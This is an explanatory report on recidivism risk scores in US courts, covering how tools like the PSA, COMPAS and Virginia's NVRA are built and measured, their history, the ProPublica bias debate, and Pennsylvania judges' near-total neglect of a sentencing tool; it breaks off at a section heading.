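# Recidivism risk scores in US courts: why judges and defence attorneys distrust them, and what context and transparency change

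## What a recidivism score is and what it can tell a court

A recidivism risk score is a number that estimates how likely someone accused or convicted of a crime is to have a new arrest or conviction, or to miss a court date. Courts in many US states give these scores to judges. The scores come from risk assessment tools, which are scoring rules that researchers build from the records of past defendants. The researchers find facts in those records that were associated with these outcomes and assign points to them. Many courts also convert the score into a risk category, usually low, moderate or high.

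Judges see the scores at two different stages. The first is pretrial release, which comes within hours or days of an arrest, when the law still presumes the person innocent. The judge decides whether the defendant goes home until trial and on what terms, such as a promise to return, check-ins with a supervising officer, or money bail. For some charges the judge can order detention. Normally a prosecutor argues for the state and a defence attorney, often a public defender, argues for the accused, while court or pretrial staff supply the score. But in the Utah counties that *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes, a judge makes the first decision alone, from a file holding the charges, the arresting officer's short sworn account and any record search the judge chooses to run.

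Sentencing follows a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. A probation officer often writes a pre-sentence report on the person's record and circumstances, and the judge may see the score there. A sentence punishes something already done, so it isn't obvious why a forecast should count. The usual answer goes back to the legal scholar Norval Morris, who argued that what the offender deserves sets a ceiling on the punishment, and that below that ceiling the judge may consider the risk of new crimes. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in *Judicature*, most sentencing uses of risk assessment follow that theory, and states have made the tools advisory. Pretrial scores are also advisory, so a judge who disagrees with one can override it.

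### From old cases to a recommendation

Developers start with closed cases. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free pretrial tool with published weights, researchers gathered about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts that use the tool. The developers then need an outcome that was recorded at the time. The PSA predicts three: a missed hearing that led the court to issue a warrant or something similar, a new arrest while on release, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA), a sentencing tool for drug and property offenders, uses a stricter outcome, a felony reconviction within three years of release.

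Developers then look for risk factors, which must precede the outcome and correlate with it but need not cause it. For larceny, the NVRA uses age, gender, prior adult felony convictions, prior adult incarcerations, and whether the person was on probation or under some other legal restraint at the time. Factors more strongly linked to the outcome get more points, and the score is the sum of those points.

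Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found, in *Man and Machine*, that most of these tools are point scales based on old statistical methods. People often call them artificial intelligence anyway. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The only machine-learning tool the two researchers found in use belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board.

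Calculating a score is statistical work, but someone has to choose the cut-off between risk categories, and the data can't determine where it should be. Virginia wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of its prison-bound drug and property offenders out of state prison, so its sentencing commission set the cut-off between "low" and "higher" risk at the score that would produce that share if judges went along. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance of reoffending should count as high. The answer depends on how many mistakes in each direction a society will accept.

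Last, the jurisdiction attaches a recommended action to the score. In Virginia, a defendant who scores under the cut-off is recommended for an alternative to prison, while the ordinary guideline sentence stands for one who scores over it. The PSA does not come with recommendations. Each court system writes its own grid matching scores to conditions of release, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how to do this. Two counties can therefore recommend different conditions for a defendant with the same scores.

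### One defendant, scored by hand

Daniel is an invented defendant, aged 22, whom police arrest for punching a man outside a bar. He is already on release for an alleged shoplifting, and ten months ago he missed a hearing in that case, for which the judge issued a warrant. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, for trespass. He has no felony or violent convictions and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. The points below come from the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The organisation's current page, *How the PSA Works*, lists the same nine factors and the same three outcomes they are used to score. A dash means that the fact does not affect that score.

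| Fact about Daniel | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Reported result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | Violence flag: yes |

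Daniel's release conditions depend on where he is. Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns a 4 for court appearance and a 5 for new arrest to Release Level 2, which requires him to obey the law, come to court, answer the reminders, and check in at least once a month. It also gives local outcomes for each score. Among Montana cases closed from 2023 to 2025, 70 percent of people with Daniel's appearance score made their court dates, and 57 percent of people with his arrest score had no new arrest. The judge may depart from the matrix because of the violent charge or the flag, and may then add a money condition.

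If the prosecutor had dropped the unproven shoplifting charge a week before the fight, Daniel's arrest score would have been 3 instead of 5, he would have had no violence flag, and Montana's grid would have put him on Level 1, with no check-ins. The missed hearing would still have counted, because under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a failure to appear counts even when the case behind it is dismissed. The manual also allows only administrative records in scoring, which excludes anything the defendant says in an interview.

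### Measuring whether the scores work

Four measures are common in this field, and an invented example can illustrate them. Suppose 100 defendants are released and 20 are later rearrested. The base rate, the share of the whole group with the predicted outcome, is 20 percent. A tool labels 30 of the 100 high risk. Of those 30, 12 are rearrested and 18 are not.

The false positive rate looks only at the 80 people who were never rearrested and asks what share of them had carried the high label: 18 out of 80, or 22.5 percent. (ProPublica's 2016 charge of racial bias against COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps its weights secret, rested on this measure.)

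AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people who are rearrested above people who are not. Pairing each of the 20 rearrested people with each of the 80 others gives 1,600 pairs. In 744 of them, only the rearrested person has the high label. In another 712, both people have the same label, so each pair counts as half. The total is 1,100 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

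Calibration is how closely the stated percentages match the actual rearrest rates. In the example, 12 of the 30 high-risk people were rearrested, so a manual that listed their rate as 40 percent would be well calibrated. A manual that listed it as 70 percent would be badly wrong, but the AUC would be the same because the ranking of people would not change.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct labels, is the worst of these measures, though it is the one most people use. The tool in the example mislabels 26 people (18 false alarms and 8 misses), while a rule that labelled nobody high risk would mislabel only 20.

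Real tools have AUCs close to the one in the invented example. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) looked separately at independent studies of over 500 people, where AUCs ran between 0.57 and 0.75. The two ranges largely overlap, yet the first paper describes its results as "good to excellent" and the second describes its results as poor to moderate. Reviewers follow different conventions for these labels, so a judge who hears only the label learns very little about how well a tool predicts.

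The sentencing evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 studies covering 597,665 people, and AUCs tended to be higher in small samples and in studies co-written by a tool's developers. Of the 16 large independent studies, 14 had a high risk of bias, in many cases because researchers could see new offences only in one state's records. The review found no eligible validation study of Virginia's NVRA. According to the state's own figures, 12 percent of drug offenders in the low category had a new felony conviction within three years, against 44 percent in the higher one. The gap was smaller for property offenders, at 19 and 38 percent.

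The most serious gap in the evidence is calibration, meaning how closely predicted reoffending rates match actual rates. Two of the 36 studies reported it, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. So for nearly every tool in the review, a sentencing court could know roughly how well the scores rank people by risk, but would have no tested estimate of how many people with a given score reoffend, which is what a judge would ask.

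### What "high risk" amounts to

*Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* reports that 8.6 percent of people with the PSA's violence flag in Kentucky, and 11 percent in New Jersey, were rearrested for a violent charge within six months. Roughly nine in ten people with the flag therefore had no such arrest. Two American Civil Liberties Union lawyers wrote the 2018 article for The Champion, the magazine of the national criminal defence bar.

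The flag does identify a higher-risk group. A later validation in Harris County, Texas, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* summarises, used more than 60,000 cases and found violent rearrests among 10.2 percent of people with the flag, nearly three times the 3.6 percent among people without it. But violent rearrest before trial is rare almost everywhere, so even a nearly threefold increase leaves the risk low. In Washington, DC, the Pretrial Services Agency (2026) reports that of the defendants facing violent or dangerous charges in fiscal year 2025, 1.3 percent, nine people, were rearrested for another such crime. A judge who reads "violence flag: yes" and pictures a likely attacker is therefore mistaken, and the flag alone does not show how low the risk is.

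The same score can also correspond to different rearrest rates in different places. Among defendants with the PSA's highest score for new arrests, 46 percent in Montana stayed arrest-free, compared with about 60 percent in New Mexico, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of 10,872 felony cases. Some of that gap may reflect which cases each state counted and how long they stayed open. Whatever the cause, a 6, the highest score, is a rank, and a court needs local data to know what rearrest rate it corresponds to. Severson and colleagues also found that the tool was worse at predicting violence than at predicting missed hearings or new arrests in general, and recommended telling judges more about how uncertain the predictions are.

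All these percentages describe groups, so a score cannot identify which one of ten flagged people will have the predicted outcome. It still gives some information about an individual, since 10 percent and 4 percent are different odds, and a judge setting conditions can reasonably treat them differently. The Champion article therefore overstates the limits of a score when it claims that one gives no information about how a specific individual will behave. It also misreads an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 as meaning that tools err 30 to 40 percent of the time. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not, in which the person who reoffended had the higher score. The number of wrong labels depends on the cut-off and the base rate.

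A risk score also doesn't show a judge how to respond to the risk. Imai and colleagues point out that it estimates what happens if the court does not intervene. It doesn't estimate whether bail would prevent a new arrest, make no difference, or make one more likely. Tools also rely on failure rates from the years that supplied their data, so their forecasts may be out of date in a court that has since started sending text reminders.

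The PSA's "new criminal arrest" outcome includes citations and summonses, and it counts arrests whether or not a conviction follows. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and people are sometimes arrested when no crime occurred. Because arrests depend so much on where police look and whom they stop, the Champion article suggests that the tools are better described as predicting the behaviour of law enforcement. That seems about right for shoplifting or drug possession, but it is less convincing for offences that victims usually report. Reconviction, the NVRA's outcome, excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but it also misses every offence that prosecutors could not prove or chose not to pursue.

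### Score context and case context

A bare score is a score or category given without percentages, error rates or underlying facts. Kentucky's pretrial system comes close to using bare scores. It requires risk levels, so it runs a version of the PSA that turns the numbers into labels such as low, moderate and high (Stanford Law School, 2019). Fazel and colleagues note that "high" might mean a 30 percent reoffending rate or a 70 percent one, and that the difference can't be determined from an AUC.

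Two kinds of information can fill that gap, and they are easily confused. The first, score context, explains the number by giving the reoffending rate at that score, the group the rate comes from, the factors that went into the score, and how often the tool is wrong. Montana's sheet supplies some of this by printing the local success rate beside each score. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's (2022) rules for using the PSA require every report to show the defendant's result on each of the nine factors and to keep the three scores separate.

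Case context is the information the tool leaves out, such as how serious the alleged offence was, how strong the evidence is, and whether the person has a job, a home or a sick parent. It can matter a great deal. For example, someone charged with a first-degree violent offence who has no criminal record will score very low on the PSA, according to its own guide. But more context does not automatically improve predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish informative facts from salient cues, such as a defendant's demeanour, that may carry almost no information, and a judge takes in both at once.

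Both kinds of information matter for Daniel's missed hearing. If he was in hospital that day, his attorney can tell the judge. That is case context, because the tool adds two points for a missed hearing whatever the reason. But the explanation is fully useful only if the report shows that the missed hearing is part of the score. If the report gives only a 4, a 5 and a flag, the judge can't see how much of the 4 came from the missed hearing. When the prosecutor then cites the hearing as a further reason for caution, it may count against Daniel twice.

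## How the scores came into US courts

Risk scores entered American criminal justice through parole, decades before judges saw them at bail or sentencing. Courts in the 1920s often set only a wide range of years, and a parole board decided how much of it a prisoner would serve. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each, such as age, type of offence and previous record, and counted how many were associated with success on parole, giving every fact the same weight.

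Illinois began using the method in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) told an audience of prison officials that newspapers were attacking parole, and that the average man wanted to know why the police should bother to catch a criminal if a board was going to release him. Burgess offered prediction as one of six conditions for a parole system that could win the public over. He thought it would help protect people from habitual criminals if officials used it cautiously.

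At Joliet prison, Burgess's colleagues had sorted 1,000 past cases into nine groups, with parole violation rates from 1.5 to 76 percent. The table at Menard had 18 groups, with rates from 1 to 99 percent. When a prisoner came up for parole, the sociologist and actuary gave the parole board a statement of his chances. The 99 percent figure is somewhat suspect, because a small group picked out of old cases rarely has such a high violation rate in new ones. Still, the board had more information than a Kentucky judge today who sees only the word "moderate".

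*Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the thinking behind these tables to the belief that some people are born criminals and need indefinite confinement. Burgess's factors included "mental age", race or nationality, and social types such as "hobo". Almost all of them dated from around the time of sentencing, so a prisoner could do very little to change his score. Clark Tibbitts, who had assisted Burgess, built a later table that counted being Black among its "black marks".

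The evidence about Burgess's own beliefs is more indirect. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society but wrote little about biological causes of crime. Stevenson and Cox are concerned that courts still use scores for their original purpose, deciding whom to confine for crimes that have not happened yet. They don't condemn today's tools for their ugly origins.

Illinois was the only state with such a tool until the 1960s. Parole boards elsewhere took them up widely in the 1970s.

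### From case management to the sentencing hearing

Prison and probation departments also wanted to know how closely to supervise the people in their charge and whether to send them to drug treatment or job training. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a commercial questionnaire published by Multi-Health Systems, serves that purpose by estimating a person's chance of reoffending and identifying problems in their life that a programme might address. People in the field call this a risk and needs assessment.

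Virginia brought prediction into sentencing for a different reason. In 1994 its legislature abolished parole, required felons to serve at least 85 percent of their terms, and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. The changes applied to felonies committed on or after January 1, 1995. According to *Overview of Virginia Sentencing Guidelines System*, a state presentation, the reform was also meant to move the lowest-risk nonviolent felons to less restrictive sanctions. Without a parole board to release these people early, the state had to identify them at sentencing.

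The Virginia Code (2014) requires the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument from a study of Virginia felons and to judge whether the 25 percent diversion goal was feasible, so the legislature had the share in mind before the tool existed. The commission's researchers examined 1,500 property and drug felons and more than 200 possible factors. The National Center for State Courts' *Risk Assessment* evaluated the resulting instrument, the NVRA, and found that it identified good candidates for diversion. The commission extended the instrument statewide in 2003.

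Like the LSI-R, COMPAS was designed for corrections. The company Northpointe first developed it in 1998, although the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a Justice Department factsheet, gives the year as 2004. The assessment takes about an hour, requires an interview, and has 137 items on topics such as family, work, relationships and attitudes. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page, it is used to assess risk and needs and to plan an offender's case from arrest to discharge.

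That description does not mention choosing a sentence. But Wisconsin's corrections staff also write pre-sentence reports, and when they attached the COMPAS results, the scores reached the judge with the rest of the file. This is how the score came to be at issue in *State v. Loomis*, the state's leading case on the subject. Questions about someone's friends and housing are a sensible way to plan treatment, but once the results are in a pre-sentence report, the same answers can count towards a longer sentence without any change to the tool.

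In 2011, the national associations of state chief judges and state court administrators endorsed principles for using risk and needs information at sentencing. Brennan and Ilarraza (2015) start from that endorsement in *Connecting the Dots*, a Northpointe white paper, and promote scores as support for sentencing decisions. By 2016, sentencing judges were receiving scores in nine states, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016): Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Kentucky, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin.

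### Bail reform and a free tool

Bail reformers had their own reasons for wanting a score. Money bail keeps people in jail because they are poor, and a prediction looked like a fairer basis for the decision. Kentucky's legislature passed a law in 2011 that made judges consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The aim, as in Virginia, was to lock up fewer low-risk people. The reforms had little or no effect on incarceration in either state, according to the research summary in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?*

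Kentucky was also the first state to test the PSA. In 2013 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, published its plan for a national pretrial tool, and in 2014 it published the results of the PSA's first six months in Kentucky. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers lists both reports in the bibliography of its page *Risk Assessment Instruments*.

New Jersey went further with its Criminal Justice Reform Act, which passed in 2014 and took effect in January 2017. The Act almost ended money bail and required the PSA in every eligible case. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, a sociology dissertation, argues that the legislature was sceptical of the score from the start. The law makes judges weigh the prosecution's and the defence's accounts of risk alongside it. The state's separate framework for recommendations also lists crimes for which the recommendation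 is "No Release", even if the defendant has the lowest possible score on both scales.

In December 2018, Congress passed the First Step Act, which required a risk tool for federal prisons. The Justice Department's tool, PATTERN, affects which prisoners can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier. Because it is used after sentencing, it is closer to Burgess's parole tables than to Virginia's NVRA.

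### ProPublica's study of Broward County

People had raised doubts about racial bias in risk scores well before 2016. Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional programme studied 532 men on work release in 2006 and found that the LSI-R had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of the African Americans as high risk, against 27.7 percent of the white men. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that scores might be adding bias to sentencing and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica did its own study.

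ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters used a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records, with an error rate of about 4 percent in a sample they checked. They counted someone as reoffending if a new charge, other than a traffic ticket, led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters classed scores of 5 and up, which the company labels medium or high, as "higher risk". They had two years of records for 7,214 people, and the table gives the results for the Black and white defendants in that group.

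| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those with the higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

The newsworthy findings were in the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to have been labelled lower risk. Some critics thought it unfair to count "medium" as higher risk. When the reporters counted only "high", the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

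Angwin and colleagues opened their article with the cases of two people. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when the owner's mother came running. Her risk score was 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 when he shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, but his risk score was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

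The pair is striking but weak evidence about race. In ProPublica's own statistical model, age was the best predictor of a higher score, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants. Borden's age may therefore explain much of her score of 8. The same model provides better evidence, because Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, criminal record and later offending. COMPAS also uses facts such as education and employment, which could produce such a gap without race being an input.

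All of these scores came from the pretrial stage. The article also covered sentencing, but the data can't show how a score affected anyone's sentence.

### Why both sides had a point

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing whichever group a defendant belonged to. The last row of the table supports the company: 63 and 59 percent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the Broward data and agreed that COMPAS passed this test, at least approximately, for cut-offs of 4 and above. She then showed that the unequal error rates follow from passing it. The link is an equation:

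FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who go on to reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool labelled low risk.

The equation follows from counting. The first term, p / (1 − p), is the number of reoffenders for every non-reoffender. Multiplying it by 1 − FNR, the share of reoffenders labelled higher-risk, gives the number of correct higher-risk labels for every non-reoffender. The middle term is the number of false alarms for every correct higher-risk label. The product of all three is the number of false alarms for every non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate.

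In an invented example, the tool scores two groups of 1,200 people. In both, it misses 35 percent of reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it labels higher risk reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rate of reoffending, which is 50 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders | 600 | 420 |
| Reoffenders with the higher-risk label | 390 | 273 |
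| Everyone with the higher-risk label | 650 | 455 |
| False alarms | 260 | 182 |
| Non-reoffenders | 600 | 780 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 23% |

Group A has a higher false alarm rate because more of its members get the label and fewer of them are non-reoffenders. The gap would disappear if the base rates were equal or the tool never raised a false alarm. Otherwise, closing it requires a trade-off. Northpointe could have narrowed the gap in Broward by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then Black defendants with a given label would have reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants with the same label, and the cut-off would have depended openly on race.

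The real figures follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. If you put the white base rate of 39 percent into the equation and keep the other figures for Black defendants the same, their false positive rate falls from 45 to about 27 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the false negative rate would probably change too, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference in base rates.

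That doesn't settle which measure of fairness should matter, and that isn't a statistical question. A judge reasonably wants to know how likely someone labelled high risk is to reoffend, which PPV measures. A defendant who won't reoffend has good reason to care more about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being wrongly labelled high risk.

Chouldechova also works out how the gap in false positive rates would affect sentences under a very crude policy, in which everyone labelled higher-risk gets the longest sentence in the permitted range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the width of the range times that gap. With a range of 6 to 18 months and Broward's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve, on average, about two and a half months longer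 than white ones. Real judges don't sentence like this, and the result also depends on a high score bringing a harsher penalty. Where a high score brings extra help, more false positives mean more people get help they didn't need.

### Problems with the Broward data

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mistakenly applied the two-year cut-off in their data only to people who did not reoffend. Their two-year file therefore included over 40 percent more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

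This should not change the false positive rates, since they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. It does change the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, which ProPublica put at 61 percent for all defendants. If the surplus reoffenders had the same mix of labels as the others, the corrected figure is about 52 percent. At that rate, a Broward judge who read "medium" or "high" as "will probably reoffend" would have been right only slightly more often than wrong.

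A deeper objection concerns the base rate, p. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that there is reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, then p is too high for that group. The equation still holds, because it is true of any outcome, but Northpointe's defence gets weaker. Equal PPVs would then mean that the label predicts arrest equally well for both groups, but a Black defendant with the label could be less dangerous than a white one.

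Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue, from a causal analysis of the Broward data, that race itself raises COMPAS scores and that models of this type worsen the bias in the data. I would put less weight on the second claim.

ProPublica assembled the Broward file from people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, years after Northpointe had built COMPAS, so it is a mistake to treat the file as the tool's training data.

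### Reformers withdraw their support

Civil rights groups had seen the tools as a possible alternative to money bail, but many now turned against them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and more than 100 other organisations signed a statement of concern about pretrial tools, as Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* reported. They still wanted to end cash bail, but objected that the scores use arrest and conviction records from a system that disproportionately arrests and charges people of colour.

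There was also little evidence that the tools had reduced jail populations, as reformers had hoped. Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, two activist groups, interviewed officials around the country for a database of pretrial tools. Only nine jurisdictions told them that the pretrial jail population had fallen after adoption, according to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*. About two-thirds did not track the effect, so they could not have known whether the tools worked, and the survey can't show that the tools failed.

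In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had spent years promoting risk assessment to courts, announced that it no longer supported the tools. That November, about 56 percent of California voters rejected Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law that would have replaced money bail with a system built on risk assessment. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, had forced the referendum. Some civil rights groups also opposed the law, because of the scores. Since such different groups opposed it, little can be inferred from the result about what voters thought of risk assessment. The vote did not affect the tools that California counties were already using.

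### How widely courts use them now

According to Stevenson and Cox, more than 1,000 counties, about a third of the US total, now use risk scores for bail and pretrial detention, and at least 27 states use them for sentencing. The county figure is older than their 2026 article. It comes from a database by the activist groups Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, and New York University's copy of the county data is titled *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools, 2019*. The groups warn that they did not find every tool and that some entries may be wrong. The number of states using the scores in sentencing rose from nine in 2016 to 27, but different ways of counting may explain part of that rise.

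The database is still the best guide to which tools were used where. Eleven states used one of a few common national tools statewide, such as the PSA, COMPAS or Virginia's pretrial instrument, as did 178 counties in other states. Seven states, including Colorado, Florida and Alaska, had developed their own. Dozens of counties had a local tool, including Baltimore, whose tool dates to 1966.

A snapshot from 2019 can't show which places have since adopted or dropped a tool, and the known changes go in both directions. Montana issued a new PSA release grid in 2026, and New Jersey still requires the PSA. Illinois, where risk scoring began, ended money bail in September 2023 and lets judges consult a risk tool, but they may not deny release based on the tool alone. Pennsylvania added a sentencing tool in 2020, ten years after its legislature ordered one.

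## What judges say about the scores

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool shows that judges can almost entirely ignore a risk score. In 2010 the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, an agency that works for more uniform sentences, to build a tool that would help judges find candidates for sentences outside prison. Courts began using it in July 2020. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) reports that judges, when asked, said they had made almost no use of it.

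### How a score became two words

The tool gives points for age, gender, prior convictions, the type of offence and any juvenile record. The total runs from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age alone, while one over 49 gets none. The total puts the defendant in a low, typical or high risk category for a new conviction within three years of release.

An early version of the tool showed the judge the score and a chart comparing the defendant with other offenders. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies on the plans, nearly all critical. Civil liberties lawyers, academics and community groups argued that the tool would bring racial bias into sentencing, and probation officers complained that it would overload their departments. Commission staff told Pruss that the law still required them to produce something. So they kept the tool and removed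 the parts that had drawn the most criticism.

The commission changed the predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction because critics had objected to the use of arrests. It also dropped a separate scale for violent crime after auditors at Carnegie Mellon University found that it produced too many false positives. The auditors had advised the commission to abandon the high-risk category and stop counting gender. It kept both but raised the cut-off for high risk.

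Judges no longer see the score itself, which was the last thing to be removed. Instead, a small box on the sentencing guideline form reads "Additional Information" for defendants in the low or high category and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" means the judge is advised to find out more, usually by ordering a pre-sentence report, which the commission hoped would lead to an alternative sentence for some people. The box gives the judge less information than a bare score, because the same two words cover the people least likely to be reconvicted and the people most likely to be.

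Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, in Philadelphia, Allegheny, Delaware, Dauphin and York counties. Some answered her invitations and others came through colleagues. She also interviewed seven or eight probation officers and current and former commission staff (her abstract and methods section give different counts). Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report.

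The interviews covered only fifteen judges, but judges who agree to talk about a risk tool are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the true rate of use may be even lower. The commission's figures are consistent with the interviews. Judges ordered reports about as often after the tool arrived as before, and the commission's first analysis found no effect on sentencing.

Most of the judges did not find the advice useful. Each already had a habit of ordering a report in every trial case, only in serious ones, or almost never, and none was looking to change it. Nearly half didn't find the reports themselves helpful, because in many counties a judge can learn the same things by talking to the defendant. Five called the tool "useless" or "worthless".

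Others barely knew that the tool existed. One judge did not believe Pruss that the county had one and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Another had wondered whether the advice would come by email or as "a winter weather alert". All but two held some mistaken belief about it, for example that it displays risk scores. The commission had promised six months of training, but the tool was introduced just as the pandemic began. The training judges do get may not help much, since one of them was attending an online class in the background while Pruss interviewed her.

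Following the advice could also have hurt the people it was supposed to help. A pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

### Distrust or organisation

Pruss blames this behaviour on three features of the organisation around the judges: each county's habits about pre-sentence reports, the changes that the commission made under pressure, and the poor state of judicial training. She thinks that algorithm aversion explains little here. Psychologists use this term, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined in 2015, for refusing an algorithm's advice in favour of a person's even when the algorithm is more accurate.

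Her best evidence is the order of the complaints. Judges first complained that the tool was useless or invisible, and they usually raised doubts about its predictions only when she probed for other concerns. A slim majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a case, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Some liked the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a longer assessment that probation departments in certain counties include in their reports. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred it to the commission's tool because it was "shinier and faster".

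About half the judges worried that the tool ignored the individual, and one objected to a formula that "takes away my ability to see the humanity" of defendants. Several raised concerns about racial bias. One noted that auditors had found the high-risk category less accurate, and thought this could count against minorities, whom police had historically arrested more often. Many thought that experienced judges didn't need the tool, although their younger colleagues might. One judge spoke of being "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven of the 15 thought they sentenced better than other judges.

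Pruss's explanation is convincing for this tool, but Pennsylvania is a poor place to compare it with distrust as an explanation, because the judges never saw a score. A judge who overlooks the words "Additional Information" on a crowded form hasn't rejected a prediction, and we can't tell whether that judge would have trusted a visible one. Distrust also had much of its effect earlier, when campaigners and probation officers persuaded the commission to strip the tool down. The organisational problem was therefore partly a product of distrust, even if the judges weren't the ones who felt it most.

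"Algorithm aversion" is also a loaded term because it implies that the algorithm predicts better than the person who ignores it. Pruss's interviews couldn't establish that. A judge who knew that auditors wanted to scrap the high-risk category had a legitimate reason to be wary.

Over half the judges wanted to see something different. One said "Show me the math", another asked for plain labels of high, moderate and low, and others wanted to know how different sentences affect reoffending, which the tool doesn't estimate. But some judges already received the fuller Ohio assessment, and they too reported that pre-sentence reports had never "dramatically changed" their minds about a sentence.

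Pruss argues that states should abolish these tools because they use up scarce money and have shown no benefit. She discloses that she contributes to campaigns against such technology. The commission's figures also show that judges ignored the tool, so that finding doesn't depend on her politics. But the case for abolition needs more evidence than a tool whose makers had removed most of its content can provide.

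### Nowhere to send low-risk offenders

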